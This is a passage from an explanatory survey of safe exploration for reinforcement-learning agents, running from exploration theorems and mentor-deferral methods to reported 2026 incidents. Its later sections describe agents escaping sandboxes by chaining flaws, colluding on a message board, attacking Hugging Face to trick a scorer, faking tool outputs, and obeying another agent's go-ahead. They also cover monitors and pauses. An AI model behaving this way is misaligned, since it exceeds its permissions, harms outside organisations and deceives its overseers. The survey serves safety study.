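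More optimism in simulation would not correct this, because the missing information is about the real world. Engineers can recover some of the lost reward by lowering $\lambda$ between tests on the real machine, as in SPiDR. Another way is to let the robot keep learning with the cautious simulator-trained policy as a fallback, as in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026).

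## General-purpose agents in open environments

Unlike a simulated robot, an agent built on a language model can affect things outside its training environment, and its designers cannot list every kind of failure in advance. The agent generates text, and software turns some of it into actions, such as running programs, opening web pages or changing files. It may work for hours on a task described in a sentence. Developers train these agents partly by reinforcement learning, on tasks scored by a program called a grader, so these agents also need a way to explore without causing harm.

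### What the earlier methods take for granted

Most of the bandit and robot methods need a cost signal. Recovery RL's designers labelled collisions, and the Mars rover measured slopes. Such a signal is harder to define for a language-model agent, because the same command can be routine or a crime, depending on who owns the computer it reaches and what the owner has allowed. Cohen and Hutter (2020) point out in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that designers could hard-code an agent to avoid every bad outcome if they could define them all, but that doing so is infeasible in complex environments.

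Some methods also start from recorded violations. A developer can build practice computers and record agents breaking into them. But the recordings cover only the kinds of harm the developer thought of, and safety critics are least reliable in unfamiliar states.

Developers can reset only some of what an agent changes. If an agent ruins the files on a virtual computer, its developer can replace the computer with a fresh copy, but nobody can unsend an email or make published data private again.

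Unlike many robots, a language-model agent can fall back on stopping. A robot dog that freezes mid-stride falls over, but an agent that stops issuing commands usually does no further harm, and a person can take over the task later. However, it is difficult to make the agent stop in time.

The remaining option is containment, where developers run agents in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer that limits what the agents' programs can affect. A sandbox serves the same purpose as a simulator, but it runs on real machines connected to other real machines. Unlike a driving policy in a simulator, an agent in a sandbox becomes more likely to escape as it gets better at finding software flaws, a skill that developers train and test for.

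### Why trying everything ends in destruction

Suppose an agent has none of these protections and can learn only by acting. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this situation with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". The agent must choose between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which. Any rule that chooses well in this problem chooses badly when the two actions are swapped, so neither optimism nor pessimism helps.

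Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a result about agents that never stop exploring. Let $h_{<t}$ be everything that has happened before step $t$. Let $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ be the discounted future reward that policy $\pi$ can expect from that point in environment $\nu$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ be the most that any policy could expect. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, with probability 1,

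$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

in every environment that a computer could simulate.

This standard is lenient about past mistakes because it compares the agent with the best policy from its current position. An agent stuck at the bottom of a pit counts as optimal if no action would get it out. But the agent must meet the standard in a very wide range of environments, including extremely strange ones.

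The theorem's only assumption about the true environment, which Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven", is that the agent never reaches a point from which it receives nearly the maximum reward forever. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible once the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to reach anything that could destroy it.

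The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose the agent keeps passing an unmarked button, has pressed it five times, and never presses it again.
2. Imagine another environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the sixth press and then gives the maximum reward forever. Everything the agent has observed fits both environments.
3. In the imagined environment, pressing the button is worth 1. The agent's actual value stays below 1 by some fixed amount, because of the No Heaven assumption, so it falls short of the best policy every time it passes the button.
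4. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the imagined environment, which contradicts the definition. It must press the button again, and by the same argument it must do so infinitely often.

The same reasoning applies to any computable sequence of actions, of any length, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If such a sequence has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent on each attempt, the chance of surviving $N$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this bound is about 37% after 1,000 attempts and one in 22,000 after 10,000. A similar theorem covers agents that only need to approach the optimum on average over time.

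Whether an agent is worse off for being unable to destroy itself depends on its task. Cohen and colleagues compare the general case to a psychiatric hospital that takes away patients' pens, because removing every means of self-harm also removes many ordinary abilities. They add that a chess program loses nothing from this restriction. An agent that can do its whole task in a harmless space can therefore explore that space exhaustively, and the theorem is a problem mainly for agents with broad access to the world.

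The theorem also gives no timescale, and nobody has to build an agent that is optimal in every computable environment. One of the researchers behind it wondered as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would let him fly, but he never tried it. A Bayesian agent, which weighs possible environments by their probability, can also decide to leave an option untested. In the paper's example, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, while an alternative gives nothing but may start giving 1 at some unknown time. After a failed attempt at step 100, the agent considers it about 99% likely that the alternative will never give a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, another attempt is worth at most 0.455, compared with 0.5 for the safe action, so the agent never tries again. If the alternative starts giving rewards at step 200, the agent misses half the available reward from then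 on. Cohen and colleagues regard this stagnation as reasonable behaviour.

### Letting a mentor do the exploring

An agent can avoid this choice if someone else knows which actions are safe. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. It hands control to a mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from watching, and otherwise takes the action it currently believes is best. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero.

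In tests on a 10×10 grid, each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. Mentee is safe only when exploring, and it can still walk into a trap because it wrongly believes the trap is a good place to go.

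Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent ranks its models of the world by probability, keeps the most probable ones until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold $\beta$, and follows the policy with the highest worst-case reward among them. Suppose it has three models of an unfamiliar command, with probabilities of 60%, 32% and 8%. The command gives a reward of 0.9 under the first two and 0 under the third, while a familiar command always gives 0.5. With $\beta = 0.9$, the agent keeps only the first two models and runs the unfamiliar command. With $\beta = 0.95$, it also keeps the third, so it runs the familiar one.

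Such an agent would never learn anything new on its own, so it sometimes defers to a mentor. It samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and defers if the mentor's reward under those models would exceed the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin. As with Mentee, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of deferring falls to zero.

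Cohen and Hutter also prove a safety result about events that have never happened before. With a suitable set of models and a high enough $\beta$, the probability that the agent never causes a given event for the first time can be made as close to 1 as desired. Designers don't have to specify the event, so no cost signal is needed. The guarantee no longer applies once the event has happened. If the mentor deletes a customer database for a good reason, the theorem no longer rules out the agent deleting one for a bad reason, unless the two cases count as different events. The agent must also start with a set of models that includes the true environment, and the calculations are intractable in general.

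### How often the agent has to ask

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study how much help an agent needs to avoid catastrophe. Each round has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of surviving every round. It never observes the probabilities and learns only by asking a mentor what to do. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's.

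Plaut and colleagues first prove a negative result: if the agent asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds, its worst-case regret approaches 1, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. In the proof, they divide the possible situations into many small sections and choose the right action separately for each, so advice about one section doesn't help in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them. Each wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of only one in 40,000, but the agent's chance of surviving the whole run is about one in 77,000.

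The positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a known family that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes. It also assumes *local generalisation*, meaning that an action the mentor took in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy in the family and updates the weights from the mentor's answers. It asks the mentor at random now and then, which keeps mistakes rare. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every past one in which the mentor took the action the algorithm is about to take, which keeps each mistake small.

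The agent's regret and its rate of asking then both fall to zero, at a speed that depends on $n$, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Without constants and logarithms, the formulas for a million rounds give:

| Dimensions | Extra chance of catastrophe, compared with the mentor | Share of rounds in which the agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 14% | 37% |
| 10 | 52% | 72% |

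With ten dimensions, halving the extra risk takes about two million times as many rounds. Ten numbers probably can't describe a language-model agent's situation, which includes its files, messages and permissions. For such agents, the result therefore shows that safe independence is possible in principle, but not that it is likely in practice.

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to agents that must also earn reward, in environments with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same initial state, so falling into a pit counts against the agent. As before, regret per step and the rate of asking the mentor approach zero, but the bound still worsens steeply with the number of dimensions. The agent is also only guaranteed to match the mentor. Plaut and colleagues describe an earlier result by Kosoy in which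 the agent can approach the best possible reward, provided that the number of states is finite and the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) proves that an agent without a mentor can still learn with vanishing average regret if it can decline to act and situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution. If every situation is far from anything familiar, however, the agent can't explore safely and can't learn a useful policy.

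### What agents did in 2026

These results assume that the agent follows the rule for when to ask or stop. But in 2026, agents at two companies went well outside their tasks. Some of this happened in training, where an agent's actions change its later behaviour, and some in evaluations, where the model's parameters stay fixed.

The most serious case began in training, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In May and June, the company started reinforcement learning runs for several research models, without enabling internet access or communication between agents in many of the training environments. On 12 May, an agent left a note for others on a shared internal service, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet. Heavy use by agents brought the shared service down on 4 July. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it and resumed cybersecurity evaluations before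 it understood the significance of the agents' communication.

The May and June events were ordinary exploration, in which agents tried unusual actions and training rewarded the ones that scored well. One agent that had to recreate a software package broke through its testing interface, copied the original and received a high reward. OpenAI found that this type of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the July attack, and that the training reinforced it. In Recovery RL, recorded violations train a critic that keeps the robot away from danger. In OpenAI's training, which had no penalty for leaving the permitted area, violations made further violations more likely.

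The attack took place during ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can exploit flaws in software. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately used the board to help each other cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Their most common reason was to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked so that they could trick it.

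Most of these agents already had the answers to their tasks, but they kept going because they had read a published description of the evaluation, which implied that a correct answer obtained by cheating would fail. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack did not raise any scores. It gave the agents limited private data and control of some of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged its involvement on 21 July.

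The independent evidence covers only part of this history because OpenAI asked the two organisations to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Greenblatt writes that they took no payment and that the effectiveness of safeguards was outside their scope. The account of what happened in training therefore comes from OpenAI. It is unflattering to the company, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes as having missed or failed to act on several earlier signs.

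OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during an evaluation and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The evaluations should have run in isolated, fictional environments, but a misconfiguration left a way out. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, according to Paganini's *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (2026). This low rate doesn't measure how readily the models misbehave, because in most of the runs they presumably had no way out. The review also looked specifically for internet access, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), so it wasn't designed to count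 misbehaviour that stayed inside the sandbox.

Another incident during training happened on 20 September. The Press Trust of India reported that month, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, that an agent in an OpenAI training run had got past its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. The immediate harm was much smaller than in July, but the company had already announced stronger isolation for its research systems.

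Both companies interrupted training in response. After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. *Path to Astra*, which the company published in September, says that this pause lasted two weeks and that its largest planned run, which had also been on hold, restarted on 28 August. After the September incident, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, says that Anthropic also temporarily halted training, but Anthropic's August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*,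 describes a narrower pause of several weeks in its higher-risk training environments.

A pause is the most conservative fallback available, and it prevents violations by stopping all exploration. OpenAI describes the downside as significant, with delays to its research.

### Telling a test from deployment

Engineers who test a policy before deploying it, as in high-confidence policy improvement, assume that it will behave the same way afterwards. This may be false for an agent with *evaluation awareness*, the ability to tell when it is being tested. Suppose an agent recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but breaks a rule in 5% of all other runs. Testers will measure a violation rate of 1%, while the rate in deployment is 5%. More tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 5%.

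In July, awareness of the test had the opposite effect. The agents knew that a program would score them, and much of their misconduct came from reasoning about that program. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's explicit reasoning about how its training or evaluation works in order to get more reward. If an agent behaves worse when it knows it is being scored, a test would overstate how badly it behaves otherwise, but the habit is still a concern if the agent's work in deployment is also scored or checked.

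After the attack, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that surround it in ChatGPT. This doesn't establish that the model recognised which setting it was in, because the instructions or the software's restrictions could produce the same drop. Whatever the cause, measurements of the deployed product are weak evidence about the research systems where the attack happened, and vice versa.

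Anthropic's incidents involved the reverse mistake, in which a real target looked like part of a test. The evaluations were meant to be fictional, and according to Paganini, the three models reacted differently from one another once there was evidence that the targets were real. Such mistakes are a problem for any design that permits bold behaviour only in a sandbox, because an agent that has learned to be bold whenever its surroundings look artificial will also be bold in a real system that looks artificial, such as a company's half-empty test server. A rule that applies everywhere, such as never using credentials without permission, doesn't depend on the agent knowing whether it is in a sandbox.

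### Reversible workspaces, permissions and approval

One could read the events of 2026 as evidence for separating exploration from execution. A software agent can experiment freely on a copy of a program and leave a person to decide whether to accept the result. At worst, a bad experiment means discarding the copy. Limited permissions filter the agent's actions, and the person acts as the mentor. On this view, OpenAI's agents caused harm because the company hadn't applied such protections consistently.

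OpenAI's report gives this considerable support. The evaluations ran without the protections on its public products, including an automatic reviewer that checks proposed actions. When OpenAI later ran the reviewer on a set of transcripts from the attack, the reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions. The company also had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour, but they weren't running on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

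These figures come from OpenAI alone, and they may be too favourable. The company used what it learned from investigating the incident to improve its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour, so testing them on the same incident is partly a test on behaviour they were improved to catch. Even a hundredfold reduction can also leave many incidents if there are enough runs. If agents compromised infrastructure in 1% of runs without protections, they would still do so 100 times in a million runs with them.

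Containment had the worst record. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. The sandbox only had to fail once, because agents used the message board to share what they found. Limited permissions would have helped more if they had covered the shared service, because the agents got out through its internet connection.

Cohen and colleagues identified a weakness in human approval in 2020. A mentor who performs a task won't stumble into a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions, but may approve one without recognising the danger. Having a person approve each step is therefore less safe than having them demonstrate the task, although it takes less of their time. If the approver can veto only what looks wrong, an agent that can disguise its actions weakens the check further. METR and Redwood found deliberately falsified tool outputs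 in more than 7% of the transcripts they examined, though the ones they saw were easy-to-notice tests.

The agent also needs a way to tell whose approval is valid. During the July attack, one agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. It had met the requirements of the ask-for-help theorems, except that the answer it accepted didn't come from a mentor. OpenAI says it is building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

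Stopping is the simplest fallback, and OpenAI is trying to train its agents to do it more often. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible, and some pursued riskier strategies the longer they worked. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If the graders reward these behaviors too readily, they will recreate the cautious learner that never tries option B. A task that no model has solved may be impossible or merely difficult, and an agent that always stopped at the 198 unsolved ExploitGym tasks would never show which of them can be solved.

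OpenAI now requires monitoring of reasoning in all training and evaluation that uses tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in July. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. As with SEVI's recovery policy, uncertainty is enough to trigger the intervention. Thirty minutes would have been short enough in July, when the agents took hours to develop a general method of cheating and days to reach Hugging Face. It would be too long for an action that takes seconds and can't be undone, such as publishing private data, so those actions need approval in advance.
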